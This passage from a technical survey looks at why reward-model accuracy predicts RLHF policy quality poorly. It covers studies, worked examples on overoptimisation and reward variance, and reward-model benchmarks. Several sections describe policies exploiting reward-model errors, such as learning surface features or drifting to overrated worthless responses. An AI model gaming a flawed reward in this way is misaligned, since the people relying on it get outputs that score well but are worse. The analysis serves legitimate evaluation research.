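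The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to give better policies, but policy quality varied widely among proxies of similar accuracy. Accuracy was also only moderately good at identifying the best policy. The policy from the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, where a policy that always ranked second would score 0.5.

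Even these correlations are uncertain. When Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with the same reward models to study the KL penalty, the correlation without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. They think a modest penalty makes training more stable and so easier to predict.

If a proxy's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The fraction $d$ of a gain in proxy score that is also a gain in gold score then depends only on the accuracy $A$. Wen and colleagues computed the curve numerically, but it simplifies to

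$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

About a tenth of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. Some of the best-of-N results were far from this curve, so those proxies must have had errors that weren't simple noise.

The choice of test prompts also matters. Accuracy on coding prompts correlated at 0.72 with best-of-N results on coding, but only at 0.24 with results on mathematics. Matching the test prompts to the task category was less useful for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.15 with results on mathematics, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects results on the others. As GPT-4o reworded a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation for PPO kept falling, while the correlation for best-of-N was less affected.

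Using responses from the policy's own starting model raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy further and the reward model has to rank good responses correctly.

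Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two gives ten pairs per prompt. This raised accuracy's correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, a small gain given the differences between repeated runs. For a fixed number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But when the researchers fixed the number of noisy comparisons that simulated annotators could make, extra responses helped best-of-N only up to a point and did not clearly help PPO. Extra responses are therefore most useful when labels are easy to obtain, as with answers that a program can check.

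### A training run judged by people

Since Wen and colleagues used reward models as the standard throughout, their results might not carry over to people. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 votes on responses from 20 chatbots. It also has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. They computed twelve metrics, seven from the votes and five from the checkable answers:

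| Data | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Accuracy | Share of individual votes predicted correctly, without ties |
| Votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations | Agreement with people's ranking of the 20 chatbots |
| Votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Agreement with the chatbots' win rates against one another |
| Votes | Separability, confidence agreement and Brier score | Whether the reward model separates the chatbots confidently, and whether that confidence is justified |
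| Checkable answers | Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the correct response scores higher |
| Checkable answers | Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses |
| Checkable answers | Maximum score and end score | Best-of-N performance at its peak and at N = 32 |
| Checkable answers | Error against ground truth | Squared shortfall from a perfect choice, averaged over N |

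The researchers then used nine popular reward models to train nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one per reward model. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model ranked highest became the preferred one, and another drawn from its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained the policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred response without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models.

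The policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on a scale like chess ratings, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Although all nine reward models were well regarded, four produced a policy no better than the starting model, which scored 1178.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which measure how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots, had almost no predictive value. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the project by the same researchers, gives figures for difficult prompts that suggest why. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 when ranking the 20 chatbots but predicted only 56.6% of individual votes, and its policy scored 1173. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a lower rank correlation, 0.76, but predicted 62.1% of votes, and its policy scored 1204. Errors on individual responses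 can average out when chatbots are ranked over thousands of votes, but DPO learns from individual pairs, so those errors affect training directly.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they used a low quantile of the category accuracies. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. That is plausible, but they chose the quantile after seeing the results, and with nine reward models the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. Two closely related models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, also have a lot of influence. On difficult prompts, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.71 between accuracy and policy score, which falls to 0.28 without those two models.

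### Two judges with nearly equal scores

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a much worse failure. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each one to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same PPO settings. The policy earned +1 when the reward model preferred its response to a fixed reference response, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on eight benchmarks collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B. The average kept improving with Qwen3-14B, although the gains came from tests of general ability, and scores in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following slipped a little.

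Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' explanations. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The better response is sympathetic, and the judge picks it, but only because it has bullet points. The researchers call this spurious correctness. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. To measure spurious correctness, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label, or summarise the human comments where a dataset had them. Gemini then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive reasons.

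On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Counting only correct verdicts with the right reasons lowers their scores to 30.6% and 44.5%. Across the judges in the study, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38.

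RRM-32B seems to account for much of that contrast. Among the other six judges, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy was thus a fair guide to most of the judges, but it did not identify RRM-32B as the one that would ruin its policy. This is a serious failure, though only a single case.

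The remedy was to reward a judge during its own training only if both its verdict and its reasons were right. Rewarding the verdict alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding both raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut spurious correctness to 29.2%. The policy's average performance rose from 53.9 before training to 59.1 with the original judge, 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone, and 61.7 with the judge trained on both.

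The check is imperfect because a judge may have a good reason that the reference explanation leaves out, and its written explanation may not be what produced its verdict. Gemini 3 Pro agreed well with human annotators about which reasons matched (an F1 score of 0.90), but the annotators checked only 53 cases from one judge. The check also can't be applied to a reward model that outputs only a number.

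### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Standard for the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ten, with flipped labels | Best-of-N | Gold reward model | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | The same ten | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | Nine released models | DPO | Human votes | Up to 0.80 (Pearson) |
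| Shang and colleagues | Thirteen released models | RLOO | Gold reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |
| Lai and colleagues | Seven generative judges | PPO | Average of eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |

The spread in the reward models' accuracy probably explains much of this. A correlation shrinks when the candidates are similar, even if accuracy predicts each one's outcome just as well. Suppose accuracy and outcome have a linear relationship with constant scatter and a correlation of 0.75. Among candidates with a third of the original spread in accuracy, the correlation falls to about 0.35. Flipping labels deliberately creates large differences in accuracy, whereas an evaluator usually has to choose between several decent models. Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation when their reward models differed in training data instead, possibly because the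 accuracies were so close.

Large differences in accuracy do affect the trained policy. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trained AI agents not to leak private information, untrained judges with accuracies between 0.43 and 0.52 made the policy worse. At higher scores, differences can stop affecting the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that PPO produced similarly good policies with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. However, policies performed much worse when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on different prompts.

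The optimiser matters because it determines which responses the reward model must score. Best-of-N only picks from what the starting policy produces, and Frick and colleagues' DPO run used a fixed set of responses from the starting model. Policy-gradient methods keep sampling from a changing policy, so accuracy on the original responses becomes less relevant. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy correlated weakly with the results of such a method, even when they measured it on the training prompts. Razin and colleagues showed that an accurate reward model can also give the policy too little to learn from if its scores are nearly equal.

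Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that more accurate judges often produced worse policies in a version of DPO that also keeps sampling from the current policy. They trained judges of creative writing that either reasoned before answering or answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak score from a gold model. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

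The way a study measures the outcome can produce a result like this. Raychev and colleagues' gold model also answered directly, so it may have shared preferences with the direct judges. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the direct judges' policies in 42 of them (52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), so the advantage may be small or absent. One of the highly rated policies also began 94% of its stories with the same line. An earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, but it also relied on other reward models to assess the results.

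Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by using human votes. Their setting was also unusually favourable to accuracy as a predictor, because most of the training prompts, the benchmark votes and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Someone who trains a medical assistant with PPO shouldn't expect accuracy on Arena votes to predict the quality of the trained policy as well.

### A test for a particular policy

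A developer can reproduce some of those favourable conditions by building the test around the policy and prompts in question:

1. Sample several hundred prompts from those the policy will face, and remove any that the reward model saw in training, including close paraphrases.
2. Collect at least four responses per prompt from the starting policy, and add some from other models. Include the reward model's favourites from a large best-of-N sample, since those resemble what optimisation will produce.
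3. Have people label the pairs without seeing the scores. For best-of-N, include many pairs of middling and poor responses. For PPO, put more of the budget into pairs of very good and middling ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) also recommends keeping the two responses alike in everything except correctness, so that length or style can't give the answer away.
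4. Report accuracy with an interval that allows for shared prompts, both overall and for each category. A rule that favours longer responses makes a useful baseline. On PPE's difficult prompts, such a rule predicted 59.8% of votes and beat five of the reward models.
5. Look separately at the responses with the highest scores. If the reference gives scores, the evaluator can use the measure from *IR³* (2026), which is the overlap between the top 10% under each reward. If the reward model explains its verdicts, read a sample of the explanations for correct ones.
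6. Run best-of-N with increasing N on the two or three best candidates, then a short training run with each, using the intended optimiser and at least two random seeds. Have people compare the resulting policies on new prompts.

If a reward model's true accuracy is 75% in each of six categories, and each category is tested on 100 pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 69.5% by chance alone. A low score in one category is therefore a reason to label more pairs in that category before rejecting the reward model.

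The final comparison also needs more votes than people often expect. With 80 votes, the margin of error is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst policies in Frick and colleagues' experiment. About 400 independent votes reduce it to 5 points.

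## Why an accurate reward model can train a policy badly

A reward model can rank most labelled pairs correctly and still produce a poor policy. Training may move the policy to responses that the labels hardly covered. The reward model may give almost the same score to everything the policy usually writes, so training makes little progress. Or the reward model's few mistakes may matter a lot in training. Accuracy alone can't reveal any of these problems, and each needs a different measurement.

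### Training moves the policy away from the labelled data

Fluri, Lang and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A small example shows how a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

Suppose one labelled response in 10,000 is of an odd kind that is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. Every other response has a true reward very close to 0.5, and the reward model scores it correctly. The mean squared error is 0.0001, and the accuracy on random pairs is about 99.98%. If the starting policy writes the odd response equally rarely, the policy that best balances score against the KL penalty is

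$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odd response makes up 1.5% of the output. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it makes up 69%, so the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.84 while the average true reward falls to 0.16. Without a penalty, the policy produces only the odd response, which is the worst possible result.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit on the damage for rewards between 0 and 1. If $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, then

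$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi)\big| \le C(\pi)\sqrt{L}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

The fraction compares how often a prompt and response occur under the policy with how often they occur in the reward model's training data. $C$ is 1 if the two frequencies always match, and it grows as the policy concentrates on prompts and responses that were rare in the data. In the example with $\lambda = 0.05$, $C$ is about 69 and $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.01, so the limit is 0.69, which is also the actual gap between score and true reward. If the policy can write something that never occurs in the data, the theorem gives no limit.

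To guarantee low regret, the data must cover the best policy as well as the trained one, because the reward model might underrate what the best policy would do. Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 theorem by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on a reward fitted in the ordinary way can fail even where one trained on a pessimistic estimate would succeed. A pessimistic estimate lowers scores that the data support poorly.

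A change in prompts also raises $C$. If coding makes up 1% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, that change alone contributes a factor of about 5 to $C$. Best-of-N is safer because it can't make any response more than N times as likely. If the prompts stay the same, $C$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{N}$, or 4 for best-of-16, and the gap in the example can't exceed 0.04.

Nobody can compute this limit for a real reward model, since $L$ requires the true reward. But it suggests two remedies: collect labels closer to what the policy will write, or keep the policy closer to what people labelled. Aouad and colleagues estimated how far the policy can usefully move. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true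 reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest, so past a certain point further optimisation has nothing to work with. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the useful KL divergence only from about 7.6 to 14.5. The square-root-of-logarithm form fitted their experiments with a gold reward model well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variance. However, the independence assumption leaves out most of what a reward model does, which is to generalise from one response to similar ones.

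### Nearly equal scores make training slow

Even if the policy stays where the reward model is accurate, it may not learn much. Razin and colleagues trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. It depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy writes each response, whereas accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

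Take a policy with four possible outputs. From best to worst, they are a, b, c and d.

| Output | Probability | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.495 | 0.98 | −1 |
| c | 0.005 | −0.98 | −0.5 |
| d | 0.005 | −1 | −0.8 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, but its variance is only about 0.04. Model 2 wrongly puts b below c and d, so it ranks four of the six pairs correctly, and its variance is about 0.99.

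In the simplest kind of policy, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes each logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Under model 1, the logit of a initially pulls ahead of the logit of b at a rate of 0.0099. Under model 2, the rate is 0.99, or 100 times as fast. Model 1 clearly separates the good outputs from the bad ones, but the policy hardly ever writes the bad ones anyway.

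Whether the slow progress is a problem depends on the true rewards. If b really is almost as good as a, the policy loses little reward. If a is far better, model 1 ranks the two correctly but understates the gap, and accuracy doesn't measure that error.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time until the policy's expected reward rises by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound by a factor of 10. The bound applies whether expected reward is measured with the true reward or the learned one, and it holds for any policy that generates text token by token using a softmax. It holds because low variance flattens the objective around the starting policy, so the gradient is small and can't grow quickly.

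This is only a loose minimum. It differs by a factor of about 3 between the two models above, although the initial rates differ by a factor of 100. High variance also doesn't guarantee fast progress. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but probably won't help, because it also amplifies the noise in those estimates. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the researchers' results. In the four-output example, the gap between a and b under model 2 is still about 20 times as large after rescaling both sets of scores to the same standard deviation.

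The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose another policy produces a and c 49.5% of the time each, and b and d rarely. Model 1 then has a variance of 0.98 and model 2 only 0.57, so the accurate model also separates the common outputs better. Razin and colleagues prove that, for policies with a separate logit for every output, one reward model can train one group of starting policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward model does the reverse. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy.

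They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of on-policy responses and responses collected from other models. For a sixth, the researchers took the gold scores and squeezed them together without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same scale before computing these figures:

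| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy | Accuracy, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell.

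After one epoch, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The experiment used six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation partly results from the experiment's design. Razin and colleagues also say that accuracy is not always negatively related to the outcome.

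A second experiment used four released reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train several policies with up to about 3 billion. The best reward model varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and higher variance makes a policy change faster. It produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much.

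Developers already use reward variance to choose training prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

### Some errors do more damage than others

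Accuracy gives every misranked pair the same weight. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the best half of all responses and ranks everything else correctly, while another reverses only the worst half. Both rank 75% of random pairs correctly. Under strong optimisation, the first model leads to responses of median quality, and the second to the best ones.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for such cases. With a KL penalty of 0.1 and scores from 0 to 1, it predicts a win rate against the starting policy of about 60% for the first policy and about 90% for the second, although both have moved the same distance from the starting policy. The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that a response's score depends only on its true quality. The second assumption is false for a reward model that overrates one style.

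Shang and colleagues study what happens on the way to the optimum, and sort errors by their effect on policy gradient training:

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy can end up producing it |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful | Training can stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best response | It loses probability anyway |
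| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign | It is too rare to affect the updates |
| A mediocre response gets a low score and is more common than the best one | Beneficial | It keeps training from stalling |

One of their simulations shows how a policy stalls. The best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad outputs with rewards of −1 split the remaining probability. The average reward is 0, so by the formula for logits, the best output's logit initially grows at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre one's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The mediocre output's logit grows so much faster that the best output's probability falls at first, even though the rewards are exactly right. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the rewards it receives barely vary, so progress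 almost stops.

If the mediocre output instead gets a score of −1, the average score drops to −0.9, the best output's logit grows at 0.095 and the mediocre one's shrinks at 0.05. In the simulation, the policy then went straight to the best output. The correct rewards have the higher initial variance, 0.82 against 0.19, so someone choosing by initial variance alone would have picked them, even though the altered rewards trained the policy better.

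Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to stalling can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. If that output's initial probability is $q$, training takes time of at least order $q^{-14/13}$ with the correct rewards and at most order $q^{-1}$ with the altered ones. Ignoring constants, the ratio of these bounds rises only tenfold when the best output becomes ten trillion times rarer. The actual ratio may be larger, since the first bound is only a minimum.

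The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and outputs that share no features. The last assumption matters most for language models. Shang and colleagues show that when a mediocre output shares features with the best one, it doesn't always hinder training, and rewarding it may even be necessary. If the two have opposing features, the policy may never reach the best output.

In an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, each prompt came with two formatting constraints. One reward gave the policy half a point for each constraint it met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. But in one such setting, the stricter reward taught it neither in about half of the runs, because answers that met both constraints were too rare.

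Errors on rare responses are benign here, but a response with a probability of 0.0001 ruined the policy in the first example. That example assumed that training continued to the optimum, whereas Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed training time. The longer that time is, the rarer a response has to be for errors on it to be benign.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn part of this into a measurement. For each prompt, the evaluator samples responses from the starting policy (they used ten) and averages their scores to get $\bar V(x)$. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, harm-aware accuracy counts the pair as correct if

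$$\hat r(x, y^-) < \max\big\{\hat r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}$$

Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. If the policy's average score is 0.6, training will tend to move away from both, so the measure does not count the error. It does count the error if the average is 0.3, because training will then tend to move toward the rejected response.

The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured the increase in gold score. The table below gives correlations and losses calculated from their published scores. For each kind of accuracy, the loss is the difference between the largest increase achieved with any reward model and the increase achieved with the most accurate one.

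| Policy | Correlation: accuracy | Correlation: harm-aware | Correlation: RewardBench 2 accuracy | Loss: accuracy | Loss: harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama models, but Shang and colleagues report that no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a difference between 0.1 and 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Both losses of 0% come from the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which was a poor choice for OLMo. For Qwen3, harm-aware accuracy was almost identical to ordinary accuracy, probably because an untrained base model's average score is so low that few errors can be excused.

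Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was a worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts, and for OLMo it ranked the reward models in nearly the reverse of the right order. The researchers had relabelled the benchmark with their gold model, so disagreement about what counts as a good response can't explain this. A more likely explanation is that the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training.

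The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward was 82.8% accurate on the training prompts. It improved OLMo more than any of the other 12 reward models did, but training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it produced responses that won only 0.9% of comparisons against the untrained version. Harm-aware accuracy was about 85% for both policies, so it did not predict this difference.

The measure can also miss harmful errors. Suppose the reward model scores an excellent preferred response below a poor one, and both scores are below the policy's average. Training then moves the policy away from the excellent response, but the pair counts as correct. If the reward model overrates everything the policy writes, $\bar V$ is too high, and many misranked pairs of responses from other models count as correct. Using on-policy pairs makes this second problem less likely.

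### What to measure besides accuracy

Before training, the evaluator should score at least ten responses per prompt from the policy and report the reward variance, with all candidate reward models on the same scale. An average can hide many prompts with almost no variance, so the share of such prompts is worth reporting too. Reading some of these prompts and their responses also helps. If the responses are equally good, the low variance is correct and the policy has little to learn from that prompt. If people see clear differences between the responses, the reward model is missing something the policy could learn.

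The evaluator should also report on-policy accuracy separately for pairs where both responses score above the policy's average, since training will favour those responses. After a short training run, the evaluator can label a fresh sample and measure accuracy again. A large drop means the policy now produces responses that the labels don't cover, so the reward model needs new labels or the training needs a stronger KL penalty.

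Reward variance can fall during training because the policy has become consistently good or because it has stalled. An evaluator can tell which by comparing the trained policy with best-of-64 sampling, which takes the response the reward model scores highest among 64 from the starting policy. If best-of-64 scores higher under the reward model, training has missed responses that the starting policy could already write. If the trained policy scores higher but people prefer the best-of-64 responses, the reward model is overrating the trained policy's responses.

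## Reading reward model benchmarks and leaderboards

Developers need labels and computing time to test reward models on their own policy, so they usually narrow down the candidates first with a public benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with responses marked as better or worse, and a leaderboard ranks reward models by their scores on it. These scores are good for ruling out weak reward models, but much less reliable for choosing among decent ones.

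### How the main benchmarks work

The Allen Institute for AI released the first reward model benchmark, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each item is a labelled pair of responses, so random guessing scores 50%. By mid-2025 the best models scored about 95%, which left little room to tell them apart, so RewardBench is now mostly of historical interest.

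RM-Bench (2024) tests whether a reward model still prefers the correct response when style varies. Its wrong responses contain deliberately inserted errors, and every response comes in plainer and more elaborate versions. On easy items the correct response has the more elaborate style, on normal items the styles match, and on hard items the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In scores reproduced by *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 got 88.9% of the easy items right but only 42.1% of the hard ones. The hard score is worse than guessing, so style often outweighed correctness, which the model's 67.6% average doesn't show.

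RMB (2024) includes both pairs of responses and longer lists, in which a model must rank the best response above all the others. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that six AI judges scored 67% to 82% on pairs from RMB's safety and code items, but only 45% to 70% on lists.

Other benchmarks are more specialised. PPE includes votes from Chatbot Arena, ReWordBench tests whether rewording changes a reward model's verdict, and several others grade individual reasoning steps. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, has 2,830 pairs of responses; the two responses in each pair differ mainly in how well they suit a particular user.

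### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2*, the successor to Ai2's first benchmark, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. ICLR 2026 lists the RewardBench 2 paper as *RewardEval*.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong responses | Who or what set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes, or models told to make subtle ones | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to agree |
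| Precise instruction following | 160 | Responses that break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary mistakes | A majority vote among model answers, then a person for every item |
| Safety | 450 | Responses that comply when they should not | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a person for half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | The construction itself; people checked the method but not every item |
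| Ties | 102 | Items written by hand with help from AI | People |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, and the right one must score highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This format is harder than pairs even if the responses are no harder to judge. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that wins 90% of them separately would win all three only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. They aren't quite independent, because all three involve the same right response, but the format probably explains much of why leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

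Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score combines two tests. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer must exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and blue 4.2, and its highest-scoring wrong answer is brown, at 3.9. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap between blue and brown is 0.3 and the spread from red to blue is 0.8. To pass both, it would have to score brown below 3.4.

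The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores. One Ties question therefore counts almost as much as five Focus questions.

### Current scores, and why they are hard to compare

In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 77.2. A month later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reported 84.1 and 86.5 for two reward models with only 8 billion parameters. Later results are similar. In *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026), the language model Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.0 by following a written evaluation procedure with optional checks, and 86.0 with extra material for individual items. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reached 85.8 with a small commercial model by averaging eight ratings of each response and adding a one-sentence hint about what to look for.

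That last figure is on a different scale. Lail and Markham left out the Ties domain and reported accuracy over all the remaining questions, which gives more weight to the large, easy domains. The same change would raise INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the leaders in June 2025, from 76.5 to 81.0. Lail and Markham also counted every tied top score as wrong, whereas Ai2 gives partial credit. With a single rating per response, GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of questions, so that rule alone could lower its score by up to 10 points.

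An AI judge's score depends on the prompt and the number of ratings as well as the model. Adding hints and averaging ratings raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.7% to 83.6%. Chen and colleagues found that pasting their evaluation material into the prompt lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.1 to 77.7, whereas using the same kind of material through their procedure raised it. An evaluator who plans to use a judge with a short prompt and one rating per response should look for a score obtained that way.

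### Gaps smaller than the sampling error

The domain for precise instruction following has only 160 prompts. At 40% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{160}} = 0.076$$

or about 7.6 points. Of the 25 models that Ai2 listed in June 2025, 21 scored between 35% and 45% in this domain, so most of their order there could be due to chance. A gap of 13 points is large enough to take seriously. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports such a gap, with 55.0% for its own reward model and 41.9% for the next best in its comparison. But that comparison was selective, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had already scored 55.3% in June 2025.

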